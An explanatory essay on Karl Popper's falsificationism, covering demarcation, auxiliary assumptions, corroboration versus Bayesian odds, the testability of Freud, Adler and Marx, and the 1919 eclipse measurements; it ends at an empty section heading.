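# Popper's falsificationism and whether ambiguous evidence can decide between rival explanations

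## What Popper said a scientific test is

Falsificationism is the view that a theory belongs to empirical science only if it rules out something observable, and that scientists learn mainly by trying to refute their theories. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) developed it in Vienna between the world wars and published it in German in 1934. Most readers learned of it through *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), the English version he helped prepare.

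Evidence is often ambiguous, in that a reasonable person could read it as favouring either of two rival explanations, or neither. People who hold opposed accounts of an event, a policy or the origin of the world often cite the same facts as confirmation. Popper thought this should surprise nobody, because people can find confirmations for nearly any theory. He proposed asking what a theory forbids. It is harder to say how well this works when people disagree about the facts themselves, and Popper's own writings already contain most of the difficulties.

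### Telling science from pseudo-science

Popper's thinking about scientific tests began in 1919, when he asked how Albert Einstein's theory of gravitation differed from the theories of Karl Marx, Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. In *Science* (1957), the text of a lecture he gave in Cambridge in 1953, he recalled that his friends admired the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler because these seemed to explain whatever happened. Einstein's theory, by contrast, had just survived a measurement at an eclipse that could have refuted it.

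Popper did not think truth could separate science from pseudo-science. Few in his circle would have said they believed Einstein's theory, and he knew that science often errs and that pseudo-science may stumble on something true. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) cited Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, which remains a scientific theory even though physicists showed it to be false. He was also dissatisfied with the usual answer, that scientists reason from observation, because astrologers too have an enormous stock of observations, in the form of horoscopes and biographies.

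Popper was also not asking which statements are meaningful, although many readers thought he was. Members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, held that a statement is meaningful if and only if observation could verify it. Popper objected that no finite number of observations can verify a universal law, so this standard would exclude the laws of physics from science and in effect let astrology in. He also saw no reason to call untestable ideas nonsense, since ancient atomism was pure speculation and still helped physics develop.

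Falsifiability could not serve as a test of meaning, because if a statement has a meaning, so does its negation. The negation of a falsifiable statement, however, may not be falsifiable. For example, "all swans are white" rules out a black swan on this pond today. Its negation, "somewhere, at some time, there is a swan that is not white", rules out nothing that anyone could observe, since no search is ever complete.

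Popper asked where to draw the line between the statements of the empirical sciences and all others, whether religious, metaphysical or pseudo-scientific. He called this the problem of demarcation. By the winter of 1919–20 he had reached seven conclusions, which he restated in the lecture roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who looks for confirmations can find them for nearly every theory.
2. A confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction. Someone ignorant of the theory would have expected a different result, and that result would have refuted it.
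3. A good theory forbids certain things to happen, and the more it forbids, the better it is.
4. A theory that no conceivable event could refute is not scientific.
5. A genuine test is an attempt to refute a theory, and some theories are more open to such attempts than others.
6. Favourable evidence counts only when it is the result of a genuine test, that is, of a serious attempt at refutation that failed.
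7. Admirers of a refuted theory can always rescue it, by adding an assumption or reinterpreting it, but the rescue destroys or at least lowers its scientific standing.

In a footnote to the lecture, Popper adds that the people running a test must agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation. This condition deserves more prominence, because without it a defender can see the result before deciding what the theory forbade.

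### One black swan

Behind these conclusions stands a piece of elementary logic. A thousand white swans do not prove that all swans are white, and one black swan contradicts it. The form of the inference is:

If T is true, then O will be observed. O is not observed. Therefore T is false.

Logicians call this valid inference *modus tollens*. The reverse inference (O is observed, therefore T is true) is invalid, because another theory may also predict O. Popper based his whole proposal on this asymmetry.

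Popper defined falsifiability precisely using basic statements, which report that a certain thing happened at a certain place and time. A theory divides all conceivable basic statements, true or false, into those it contradicts, which Popper called its potential falsifiers, and those it permits. The theory is falsifiable if it has at least one potential falsifier. "It will rain here tomorrow" has many, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" has none because it allows every possible outcome.

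On this definition, a theory's empirical content lies wholly in what it excludes. The theory contains no claim about the reports it permits, not even that any of them is true. Agreement between a theory and the facts can therefore count for little, as Popper illustrated with swans. From "all swans are white" it follows that any given place contains either no swan or a white one. Almost every place in the universe contains no swan, and so fits both this description and the one that follows from "all swans are black". If such instances counted as support, both theories would have overwhelming support.

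Falsifiability also comes in degrees. One theory is more falsifiable than another if it excludes everything the other excludes and something more. A forecast of rain between two and three o'clock tomorrow is more falsifiable than a forecast of rain tomorrow, because it fails if the day is dry and also if it rains only at four.

### What a failed prediction refutes

So far the logic is clean. In practice a theory hardly ever yields a prediction by itself.

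Suppose that a car will not start and its owner thinks the battery is flat. Call this theory T. She predicts that the engine will start if she connects the battery to that of another car: call this O. The prediction needs more than T. It needs the auxiliary assumptions that the cables are sound, that the clamps grip and that the other car's battery holds a charge. Call these together A. The engine stays silent. The valid inference is now:

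If T and A are both true, then O. Not O. Therefore T and A are not both true.

When a prediction fails, at least one of the statements used to derive it is false, but logic cannot be used to determine which. Philosophers usually associate this point with the French physicist Pierre Duhem, but Popper made it too. He wrote that *modus tollens* falsifies the whole system from which the prediction followed, and that nobody can say the failure has specifically refuted any single statement in it.

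Popper's advice on where to put the blame is sensible but fairly thin. If physicists add a new, more general hypothesis to an old, well-tested theory, and a new consequence of that hypothesis fails, they may reasonably blame the hypothesis. Otherwise they have to guess, guided by further tests and what Popper called scientific instinct. Sometimes the fault lies in an assumption that seemed too obvious to question. Einstein made his advance by altering one such assumption, that two distant events are simultaneous for all observers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the Popperian answer is that repeated tests usually show where the fault lies, though never with certainty. The owner of the car, for example, can borrow another set of cables. This answer works well for cars and much of physics, but less well for an event that happened once and left few traces.

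Anyone who wants to protect a favourite theory can use the same gap in the logic. In the passages reprinted in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper lists the main ways to do this: add a new auxiliary assumption, quietly change a definition, doubt the experimenter's competence or honesty, or doubt the acumen of the theorist who derived the awkward prediction. He conceded that these moves are always available and that one cannot tell from a theory's logical form whether its supporters will use them.

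Popper proposed a rule for adding auxiliary assumptions to a theory. An addition is acceptable only if it makes the system as a whole more testable, meaning that the system forbids more than it did before. A change that removes the conflict with a failed prediction without adding anything testable is ad hoc. If the car's owner says that the cables must be corroded, she has made a further claim that anyone can check by looking. But if she says that this battery never responds when somebody is testing it, she has protected her theory by making it untestable. Popper's own example of a good addition was Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle in atomic physics. His example of a bad one was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's hypothesis that moving bodies contract, which, as he then saw it, served only to reconcile the existing theory with Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment.

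Popper's rule still allowed scientists to dismiss a single unrepeatable measurement as an error. He also thought some stubbornness was useful, since people who accept defeat too easily may never discover that they were very nearly right. He gave no figure for how much stubbornness is too much, and probably could not have.

Falsifiability is therefore different from falsification. Popper called falsifiability "a purely logical affair" because it depends only on whether a theory has potential falsifiers, not on whether anybody would accept a given result as a refutation. Falsification is the accepted refutation itself, and it also requires scientists to have accepted basic statements that contradict the theory. A few stray statements are not enough. Scientists need a reproducible effect, described by a low-level hypothesis that has itself passed tests.

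Once these conditions hold, Popper wanted scientists in general to treat the refutation as final. This is a rule of method and doesn't make the refutation a proof. He wrote in 1934 that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because someone can always maintain that the results are unreliable or that the discrepancy will disappear as understanding advances. Critics who object that experiments never strictly disprove theories are making a point that Popper had already made.

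This defence seems to us to have a real drawback. If a theory can be scientific when one person holds it and dogma when another does, then applying the criterion partly means judging how people behave. Popper accepted this. He held that the question of whether a system is empirical makes sense only with reference to the methods people apply to it.

### Who decides what happened

A refutation needs a premise, the basic statement that contradicts the theory. Where does that come from?

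Popper argued that any observation report, however simple, has consequences that someone could check in turn. "The needle stands at five" implies that a second observer will read five, that a photograph will show five and that the instrument will pass an inspection. This checking could go on indefinitely. In practice, investigators stop at statements that are especially easy to test and on which they expect to agree, and they decide to accept these for the time being. What they saw may lead them to that decision, but it does not prove the statements.

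Popper compared the procedure with trial by jury, with the verdict standing for the basic statement and the body of law for the system of theories. The jury answers a question of fact, and the law determines which question the court puts to it and how. The jury reaches its verdict under rules meant to help it find the truth. The judge then treats the verdict as a true statement of fact and applies the law to it. But the jury's acceptance does not make the verdict true, and a higher court may quash it.

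His other image is of a building on piles above a swamp. The builders drive the piles down and stop when they seem firm enough to carry the structure, even though none has reached solid ground.

This makes refutation depend on a decision, but Popper argued that science still differs from convention in where the decision enters. The thinkers he called conventionalists chose their general laws by agreement, for simplicity, and then interpreted observations to fit them. He wanted scientists to agree only on particular reports and to judge the laws by them.

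But theories also shape the reports, and Popper insisted on this as firmly as any of his later critics. He once opened a lecture to physics students in Vienna by telling them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Observation starts from a question or an interest, and a description needs words that already sort things into kinds. Observation can go wrong for the same reason. Most people who dissected hearts before William Harvey, the seventeenth-century physician who worked out the circulation of the blood, saw what they expected to see. Popper later added that this is one of the main reasons verifications are so deceptively easy to find.

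Popper did not think this undid his account. Investigators accept reports at their own risk, but they can still use them to try to refute a theory, and the asymmetry between proof and refutation holds relative to those reports. This reply is sound, but it assumes that supporters of rival theories can agree on some reports. If scientific observers could no longer agree on any, Popper wrote, there would be a new "Babel of Tongues" and the edifice of science would soon lie in ruins. He described this as a remote catastrophe, but on a small scale it is quite ordinary for two parties to watch the same event and be unable to agree on any description of it that would count against either of them.

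### Corroboration

Popper called a theory corroborated when it had survived serious attempts to refute it. Corroboration means less than "confirmation" usually does, because it describes only how the theory has fared in past tests. It is also relative to the basic statements that investigators had accepted by a given date. A well-corroborated theory can therefore be refuted later, even though whether it is true does not change over time.

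The number of favourable cases matters much less than the severity of the tests. People have presumably seen black crows far more often than they have measured the charge on the electron, but Popper judged the physicist Robert Millikan's value for that charge to be better corroborated than "all crows are black". An exact figure is easier to refute than a loose generalisation, so surviving a test counts for more. Popper gave palmists no credit for successful prophecies, because such cautious, imprecise prophecies were very likely to succeed from the start.

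Popper refused to conclude, as most people would, that a well-corroborated theory is probably true. He argued that, in general, the more content a theory has, meaning the more it excludes, the less probable it is. For example, rain between two and three o'clock tomorrow can never be more probable than rain at some time tomorrow, whatever the evidence, because every case of the first is also a case of the second. Scientists want theories that exclude a great deal. Anyone who valued high probability above everything should instead assert as little as possible, and would do best with certain but useless statements such as "it will rain or not rain".

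Popper's second argument goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who denied that we can logically infer unobserved cases from observed ones. If we call a theory probable, meaning that we can rely on it to some degree, we make a further claim about the world, and that claim also needs support. If we say that this claim is only probable too, we make yet another claim that needs support, and so on without end.

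### The same demand in terms of odds

Many scientists and philosophers think that Popper threw away a useful tool here. The tool is Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes and follows directly from the definition of conditional probability. For two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence E, it reads:

P(H₁ given E) / P(H₂ given E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E given H₁) / P(E given H₂)]

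The left side is the posterior odds, the odds between the two hypotheses after taking E into account. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, the odds before that. The last ratio, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of E if H₁ is true divided by its probability if H₂ is true. Some writers call it the Bayes factor.

Suppose the fault in the stalled car is in either the battery or the starter motor, and a mechanic puts the probability that it is the battery at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. The owner, who thinks it is the battery, turns the key again and nothing happens, as she expected. But if that result has a probability of 90 per cent under either theory, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4, so the result gives her no reason to favour the battery over the starter motor.

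Now she connects the second car. If the battery is at fault, the engine has a 90 per cent chance of starting, allowing for problems such as bad cables. If the starter motor is at fault, the chance is 10 per cent. If the engine starts, the likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds that the battery is at fault rise from 1:4 to 9:4, and the probability rises from 20 to about 69 per cent. If it doesn't start, the ratio is 10/90, or 1/9, so the odds fall to 1:36, a probability of about 3 per cent.

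The battery theory keeps 3 per cent because the fault may lie in A rather than T. Suppose the cables are old and let the engine start only half the time, even when the battery is the trouble. A failure then has a probability of 50 per cent on the battery theory and still 90 per cent on the other. The odds on the battery theory drop only to 1 to 7.2, a probability of about 12 per cent. So the same failed prediction can nearly rule out the theory or only weaken it, depending on how much people trust an auxiliary assumption. Two mechanics who disagree about the cables will disagree about what the failure shows, even if both reason well.

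Writers who favour Bayes' rule think this arithmetic captures Popper's best advice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says he was wrong to refuse to assign probabilities to hypotheses, since evidence commonly raises or lowers rational confidence without settling anything. But it says he was right to value risky predictions, because a successful one has a large Bayes factor. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) likewise measures a test's severity by how far the likelihood ratio departs from 1.

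That paper also explains what is wrong with ad hoc changes. A theory with adjustable parts should be judged by the average probability it gives the evidence over all the settings it allows. Suppose a theory has a hundred equally likely settings, and one gives the data a probability of 1 while the rest give it 0. The average is 1 in 100. If a rival with nothing to adjust gives the data a probability of one half, the data favor the rival by 50 to 1. The paper presents this approach as a resolution of Duhem's difficulty, which seems too strong to us. The calculation shows how to divide blame between T and A once people have put numbers on both, but much of the disagreement in hard cases is about those numbers.

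Popper's argument from content is mathematically correct, but it has less force than he supposed. It compares a bold statement with a weaker one that follows from it, whereas a test usually compares theories that contradict each other. In such a test, a bolder theory can become more probable than its rival if it gave a high probability to an observed result that the rival made unlikely. The outcome also depends on the prior probabilities, and Bayes' rule can't be applied without them.

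Some statisticians have sought a position between the two camps. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) keeps Popper's demand that a good study give a theory a real chance to fail, but argues that his specific ideas about testing need substantial modification and notes that his attempts to define corroboration are generally regarded as failures. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) proposes measuring corroboration by likelihood, the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis. Likelihood meets Popper's condition that a measure of corroboration must not be a probability, because it is not the probability of the hypothesis and the likelihoods of rival hypotheses need not add up to one. Someone who distrusts prior probabilities as much as Popper did can still calculate and report the likelihood ratio without multiplying it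 by prior odds.

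## Freud, Adler and Marx: theories that fitted every case

Popper's distrust of easy confirmation began with people he knew. Around 1919, when he was about seventeen, he did social work with children in working-class districts of Vienna, where the psychiatrist Alfred Adler had set up guidance clinics. Adler was a former associate of Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. Freud traced much of human behaviour to unconscious wishes, many of them sexual and dating from childhood, while Adler traced it to feelings of inferiority and the effort to overcome them.

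In *Science*, Popper recalled telling Adler about a child whose case did not seem particularly Adlerian. Adler easily explained it by inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. Slightly shocked, Popper asked how he could be so sure. "Because of my thousandfold experience," Adler said. Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it "thousand-and-one-fold".

Popper told this story more than thirty years later, and Adler's account does not survive. Still, Popper's point is fair. He suspected that Adler's earlier cases were no sounder than the new one. If Adler had interpreted each case in light of earlier ones and then counted it as further support, the number of cases showed only that he could interpret them in his own terms.

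### The drowning child

Popper illustrated the problem with two imaginary men. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffers from repression, perhaps of some part of his Oedipus complex (a child's desire for one parent and rivalry with the other), and that the second has achieved sublimation, the redirection of such an impulse towards something society values. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt the rescue.

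Popper could not think of any human behaviour that would contradict Freud's or Adler's theory. The theories' admirers thought this was the best argument for them, but he came to think it was their main weakness.

The likelihood ratio shows why such cases cannot decide between Freud and Adler. Suppose a Freudian and an Adlerian each give a rescue a probability of 50 per cent and a drowning the same. The likelihood ratio is then 1 whichever happens, so the odds between the two theories do not change, however many such cases are collected. But if each case favoured Adler very slightly, with a ratio of 1.01, and the cases were independent, a thousand of them would multiply the odds in his favour by about 21,000. So Adler was right that long experience can count for a great deal, provided that the individual cases tend to favour one theory.

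Even this calculation is generous to Freud and Adler, because neither theory assigned a probability to a rescue. Popper's imaginary analysts explain each act after learning what it was.

The example has weaknesses. Popper invented the case and supplied both explanations. In *Freud and his Critics* (1993), the historian Paul Robinson objects that it makes little psychoanalytic sense to treat a deliberate drowning as an instance of repression. An analyst might more naturally say that repression had failed. Two theories can also fit an act equally well and still differ about what led up to it. Freud and Adler made different claims about childhood, and an investigator could in principle look for evidence there.

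### What Popper accused each theory of

Popper's Marxist friends found confirmation of their theory on every page of the newspaper, in the news, in how the paper presented it, and especially in what it left out. Marxists and Freudians also used their theories to explain why people disagreed with them. Marxists said that a critic was defending a class interest, and Freudians said that the critic had repressions that nobody had yet analysed.

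Popper objected to psychoanalysis and Marxism for different reasons, though the difference is easy to miss in the lecture. He thought that psychoanalysis had never been testable, whereas Marxism had been testable, had failed, and had survived only because its followers reinterpreted it.

Popper's view of psychoanalysis hardly changed. Grünbaum, in *The Degeneration of Popper's Theory of Demarcation* (1989), quotes him as writing in 1974 that Freud's theory "simply does not have potential falsifiers". Popper did not infer from this that Freud and Adler were wrong, and he thought that much of what they said was important and might one day become part of a testable psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly classifies psychoanalysis as a pre-science by his criterion, and astrology as a pseudo-science.

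In a footnote to the lecture, Popper asked analysts what a patient could do or say that would refute psychoanalysis itself, not just a particular diagnosis. He doubted that they had ever agreed on an answer, and thought that concepts such as ambivalence, the presence of opposite feelings towards the same person, would make agreement difficult. He also asked how far the analyst's expectations influenced what patients said, and this question proved more damaging.

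Karl Marx, by contrast, had made definite predictions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Popper's reading, Marx predicted that capitalism would destroy itself, that joint ownership of the means of production would replace it, and that this would happen first in the most highly developed economies. Popper thought that events had refuted these predictions by the middle of the twentieth century. Free-market economies had survived, and the first communist revolutions had come in relatively undeveloped countries. Marxists could blame counter-revolutionaries for capitalism's survival, but this change to the theory was ad hoc because they did not specify which actions had saved capitalism or what anyone should now expect to observe.

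Popper saw Marxists in Austria between the wars treat fascism as a necessary step towards the collapse of capitalism, so they could count even the rise of their worst enemies as progress. He called this "reinforced dogmatism" and criticised the Marxists' use of dialectic, a doctrine taken from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel in which contradictions drive history forward. He thought it let them absorb contrary evidence without giving up any part of their theory.

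### What would count against Freud

One possible observation that would contradict psychoanalysis is enough to answer Popper's charge that it is unfalsifiable. The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum thought there were many, and set them out in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). He wanted to show that the theory was testable because he thought it failed the tests.

Grünbaum's argument starts from Freud's claims about causes. If one condition is necessary for another, the second should never occur without the first. In 1895 Freud attributed anxiety neurosis to disturbances in the patient's current sexual life. He wrote that critics could refute him by presenting cases of phobia in people whose sexual life was normal, though he seems not to have expected them to succeed.

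Grünbaum's favourite example was Freud's now-discarded theory that repressed homosexual desire causes paranoia. Grünbaum argued that, if the theory were true, male paranoia should become less common as the taboo on homosexuality weakens. This prediction needs auxiliary assumptions, such as that a weaker taboo means less repression and that psychiatrists go on diagnosing paranoia in the same way. If the prediction failed, a defender could blame one of these assumptions. But physicists need auxiliary assumptions too, and Popper did not call their theories untestable for that reason.

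Grünbaum also found a risky claim in Freud's answer to critics who said that patients merely accept what their analysts suggest. In lectures he gave during the First World War, Freud replied that a doctor can easily persuade a patient of a false theory, but that this affects only the patient's intelligence, not the illness. The patient will recover only if the ideas the doctor offers "tally with what is real in him". According to Grünbaum, this implies that neuroses do not clear up by themselves and that treatments which offer no such insight do not cure them. Doctors can check both claims. Robinson thinks Grünbaum built far too much on one sentence in a popular lecture, and Freud does not seem to have relied chiefly on that sentence. But anyone who uses it as a defence is still committed to both claims.

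By then, psychologists had tested many of Freud's ideas. Robinson reports that Seymour Fisher and Roger Greenberg reviewed a vast number of studies in 1977 and concluded that many scientific observations contradicted Freud's theory of dreams. If they were right, that theory must have ruled out some observations.

Grünbaum and Popper agreed that psychoanalysis fell short of scientific standards but disagreed about why. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum wrote that his core argument was that Freud's arguments and evidence failed to support the main parts of his theory of repression. He said this had nothing to do with testability. He also thought Popper's standard was too permissive, and complained in an interview with the website Simply Charly that it counts "The moon is made of green cheese" as scientific.

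### Whether Freud gave way

Freud's theory might have been testable even if he never accepted evidence against it. Grünbaum thought Freud did sometimes accept such evidence, and Grünbaum's main example was the seduction theory. In the mid-1890s Freud held that hysteria, then a common diagnosis for symptoms with no evident physical cause, resulted from sexual abuse in childhood. On 21 September 1897 he wrote to his friend Wilhelm Fliess that he no longer believed this.

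Grünbaum took the letter as proof that adverse evidence had forced Freud to retreat. Robinson replies that the letter contains no new evidence, and that Freud had simply come to find it improbable that abuse was as widespread as the theory required. Robinson's reply slightly understates the evidence in the letter. In the translation on the Norwegian site Tidsånd, the first reason Freud gives is his continual failure to bring a single analysis to a real conclusion. Repeated failure in treatment is evidence of a kind, although it bears on his method as well as on his theory.

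Freud also changed his mind more slowly than is usually claimed. Robinson finds that Freud had doubts before the letter and revived hopes after it. Freud maintained to the end of his life that real abuse caused some neuroses, but he came to treat many patients' accounts of abuse as fantasies that expressed their own childhood wishes.

Those accounts had been his evidence for the seduction theory, and they now became evidence for its successor. Patients would describe such scenes under either theory, so the descriptions could not decide between them. A third possibility was that Freud had prompted them. He wrote in 1896 that his patients knew nothing of these scenes before treatment and that only "the strongest compulsion of the treatment" could induce them to reproduce the scenes. He meant this as an argument that the scenes were genuine, but a sceptic could read it as almost an admission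 that he had prompted the descriptions. Testimony from outside the consulting room, such as from adults who had been in the household at the time, might have distinguished between the three explanations.

### The woman and the photographer

Grünbaum's other main example was Freud's *A Case of Paranoia Running Counter to the Psycho-Analytic Theory of the Disease* (1915; in English in his *Collected Papers*), whose title seems to suggest a refutation. A lawyer had brought Freud a woman of thirty who believed that her lover had arranged for hidden witnesses to photograph them together. While visiting her lover's rooms, she had heard a knock or tick from the direction of a curtained window. On the stairs afterwards she passed two men whispering, one of them carrying something like a box. She decided that the box was a camera and that the sound had been its shutter.

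According to Freud's theory of paranoia, the imagined persecutor should be the same sex as the patient. But one patient, a woman who believed she had been photographed, named a man as her persecutor, and Freud could find no sign of a woman's influence. He wrote that the case "emphatically contradicted" the theory. Either the theory was wrong, or the woman was not paranoid and somebody really had photographed her. Grünbaum admired Freud for stating the alternatives so plainly.

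But Freud put off the decision and asked to see her again. At the second interview she mentioned an earlier visit to the man's rooms. The day after that visit, the man had come to her office and spoken quietly with her supervisor, an elderly woman with white hair like her mother's. She became convinced that he was telling the supervisor about their meeting, and that he and the supervisor were lovers. Freud concluded that the supervisor stood for the mother and was the original persecutor, which made the case fit his theory.

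Freud reasonably asked for a second interview, since the first account might have been incomplete. But he did not decide beforehand what would count against his theory. The patient lived with her mother and worked under a woman, so he was likely to find somebody who could fill the role. Suppose the chance of this was 95 per cent if his theory was true and 80 per cent if it was false. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which is very weak support. The new facts are also ambiguous, because the patient had suspected her supervisor but again accused her lover of treachery.

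Freud then proposed that she had misremembered asking about the noise at the time, and finally that there had been no noise, only a bodily sensation that she had projected outwards. He admitted that he could not prove the first suggestion, since he had never met the man and had not continued the analysis.

Robinson thinks a follower of Popper would find this episode incriminating, and it is hard to disagree. The Swedish writer Billy Larsson (2024) goes much further and argues that Freud probably fabricated the case. Freud wrote that he had disguised the setting but changed nothing else. Without independent records, it is hard to tell whether the case is real, but even if every word of Freud's paper is true, it is weak evidence that he was willing to be refuted.

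Popper set out his fuller case against Freud in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, which he published in 1983 but had mostly written in the 1950s. It is therefore better read as a defence of his position than as a point-by-point answer to Grünbaum. In it he discusses Freud's theory that every dream fulfils a wish. Freud conceded that nightmares look like counterexamples, but said the objection was easy to parry because the theory concerned the hidden thoughts that interpretation uncovers, not the dream as the dreamer remembers it. Popper objected to this eagerness to parry, because a critical investigator would have asked which nightmares, if any, would refute the theory.

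Robinson, who generally defends Freud, gives an even better example. When a patient reported dreams that seemed to contain no hidden wish, Freud interpreted them as fulfilling her wish to prove his theory wrong.

### Whether Marx made the predictions

Richard Hudelson and other philosophers who defend Marx argue that Popper misread him. They say Marx described what would happen in a capitalist economy under certain conditions, and did not prophesy a course that every country must follow. They can cite a letter of 1877 in which Marx wrote that if Russia became a capitalist country on the Western European model, it would have to endure the laws of that system like any other country. He then warned against turning his sketch of Western Europe into a theory of the path all nations are fated to follow.

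This reply works for Russia, because a revolution in a country that was only partly capitalist does not contradict a claim about what developed capitalism does. It works much less well for Britain or Germany, where the conditions did hold and capitalism survived.

Marx set no date for the collapse of capitalism, as a defender could point out, so he predicted only that it would happen at some time. No observation can refute that, just as no search can refute the claim that a swan of another colour exists somewhere. Popper could call Marx's theory testable only by reading a rough time limit into it. This was reasonable, because Marx and his early followers expected a revolution fairly soon, but the limit came from their expectations as much as from the theory.

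Some of the later amendments to Marx's theory could also be tested. Marx expected the misery of workers to increase under capitalism. When wages rose in the industrial countries, some Marxists explained that employers there were now exploiting the peoples of the colonies instead. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper replied that workers also prospered in countries such as Sweden and Denmark, where colonial exploitation was absent or negligible. If he could test the amendment against conditions in Scandinavia, it was not ad hoc by his own rule, even though the evidence counted against it.

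### Theories and the people who use them

In Marx's case, then, the fault lay mostly with followers who would not say what they now expected to happen, although the missing dates made this easier for them. Psychoanalysis is harder to judge because it makes many different kinds of claims. Louis Sass (1998) seems about right that some of Freud's claims, such as the one about paranoia, may yield predictions that evidence could refute, while many others clearly do not. Popper was wrong to say that psychoanalysis had no potential falsifiers, but he was right about a style of interpretation in which the analyst can read a patient's "no" as a hidden "yes".

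Robinson defends that flexibility by arguing that people are complicated and may do the same thing for different reasons. That is true, just as one fever may come from malaria and another from influenza. But a doctor can tell the two illnesses apart by examining the patient's blood, which is evidence independent of the fever. Freud's theory provided no comparable test to show whether a man had repressed an impulse or sublimated it, so even a scrupulous analyst would have had to work around that gap.

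Psychologists have since turned repression, which Freud called the cornerstone of psychoanalysis, into a definite claim. It holds that the mind can unconsciously block all memory of a traumatic event and that the person can recover the memory intact years later. In *The Return of the Repressed* (2019), Henry Otgaar, Mark Howe, Lawrence Patihis and colleagues reviewed the research and found no convincing evidence that this happens. People usually remember traumatic events well. When they seem not to, there are simpler explanations, such as ordinary forgetting or a child's failure to understand at the time that the event was abuse. Yet across the surveys the review examined, about 58 per cent of people still believed in repressed memories.

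The psychologist Chris Brewin replied in *Tilting at Windmills* (2021) that such attacks target an unconscious mechanism, whereas many people who speak of repression may mean a deliberate effort to keep a memory away. That is a reasonable point about how people use the word, but it does not support the stronger claim, because evidence that people can push a memory aside on purpose does not show that they also do it unconsciously.

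## The 1919 eclipse: whether the plates favoured Einstein

The eclipse that impressed Popper took place on 29 May 1919. British astronomers photographed it from Brazil and an island off West Africa, and in November they announced that it had confirmed general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravitation. Einstein's prediction looks like an ideal example of a risky one, because he had named a number in advance and his theory had no adjustable part that could change it. One of the three telescopes, however, gave nearly the number expected from Newton's law, and the astronomers set its photographs aside. Historians, philosophers and physicists have argued since 1980 about whether the astronomers had good reason to do so.

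### What the astronomers measured

If gravity bends light, a star whose light passes close to the Sun will appear slightly farther from the Sun than it really is. The Sun's glare normally hides such stars, but during a total eclipse the Moon blocks the glare for a few minutes. Astronomers photograph the stars around the covered Sun on glass plates. They also photograph the same stars at night, some months earlier or later, and compare the positions.

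Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal and head of the Greenwich observatory, organised the expeditions with the Cambridge astronomer Arthur Eddington. *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920) set out three possibilities. Gravity might not affect light at all. Light might fall towards the Sun as ordinary matter does under Newton's law, which would shift a star at the Sun's edge by 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Or Einstein's theory might be right, and the shift would be 1.75 arcseconds, twice as large because the Sun also curves the space through which the light travels.

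Einstein had predicted the smaller shift in 1911, before he completed his theory. Dyson and Eddington called it the Newtonian value. The label was fair, since Henry Cavendish and Johann von Soldner had calculated it from Newtonian physics more than a century earlier, as Will (2014) notes in *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*.

The images move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre on the plates, and other things can move them too. For a star at position (x, y), the astronomers wrote the shift in the y direction as:

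Dy = f + d·x + e·y + α·E

Here f allows for the centres of the two plates not being exactly aligned, d for a slight rotation between the plates, and e for a difference in scale. E is the pattern of bending, which decreases in inverse proportion to a star's distance from the Sun's centre. Einstein's theory and the Newtonian calculation predict the same pattern, and their predictions differ only in its size, α.

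A change of scale is the most troublesome of these effects because, like gravity, it shifts star images outwards. It shifts the images farthest from the Sun most, whereas gravity shifts the nearest most, so astronomers can separate the two if they have good images of stars at various distances from the Sun.

### Three telescopes

Dyson had pointed out in 1917 that during this eclipse the Sun would be in front of the Hyades, a group of unusually bright stars. Eddington and a clockmaker, Edwin Cottingham, went to the island of Principe. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson, both from Greenwich, took two telescopes to Sobral in northern Brazil.

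The best photographs came from a telescope with a 4-inch lens, which the Sobral party had brought as a secondary instrument. Seven plates each showed seven stars, and together they gave a deflection of 1.98 arcseconds. The report gave a "probable error" of 0.12, meaning that half of all errors should be smaller. Scientists now use the standard deviation, which is about 1.48 times as large, and would write the result as 1.98 ± 0.18 arcseconds.

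Cloud spoiled most of the plates Eddington took on Principe. He could use only two of the sixteen, each showing five stars. That was too few stars to determine the plate scale, so he worked it out from photographs of another part of the sky, taken with the same lens at Oxford and on the island. He obtained a deflection of 1.61 ± 0.45 arcseconds.

The second telescope at Sobral was an astrograph, designed to photograph a wide field of stars. It lost focus during the eclipse and was back in focus at night, although nobody had adjusted it. The observers suspected that the Sun's heat had distorted the mirror that fed it light. The images were so poor that the Greenwich staff measured them in only one direction.

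The deflection calculated from these plates depended on the assumed effect of the heat. If the heat had changed the telescope's scale, as a straightforward fit to the measurements suggested, the deflection was 0.93 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian value. If it had only blurred the images, the deflection was 1.52 arcseconds, much closer to Einstein's value. The first explanation required a change of scale about four times what the atmosphere and the Earth's motion would ordinarily produce. The report gave both figures, without a margin of error for either. In Popper's terms, the astronomers declined to accept "the deflection was 0.93 arcseconds" as a basic statement.

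### The charge of bias

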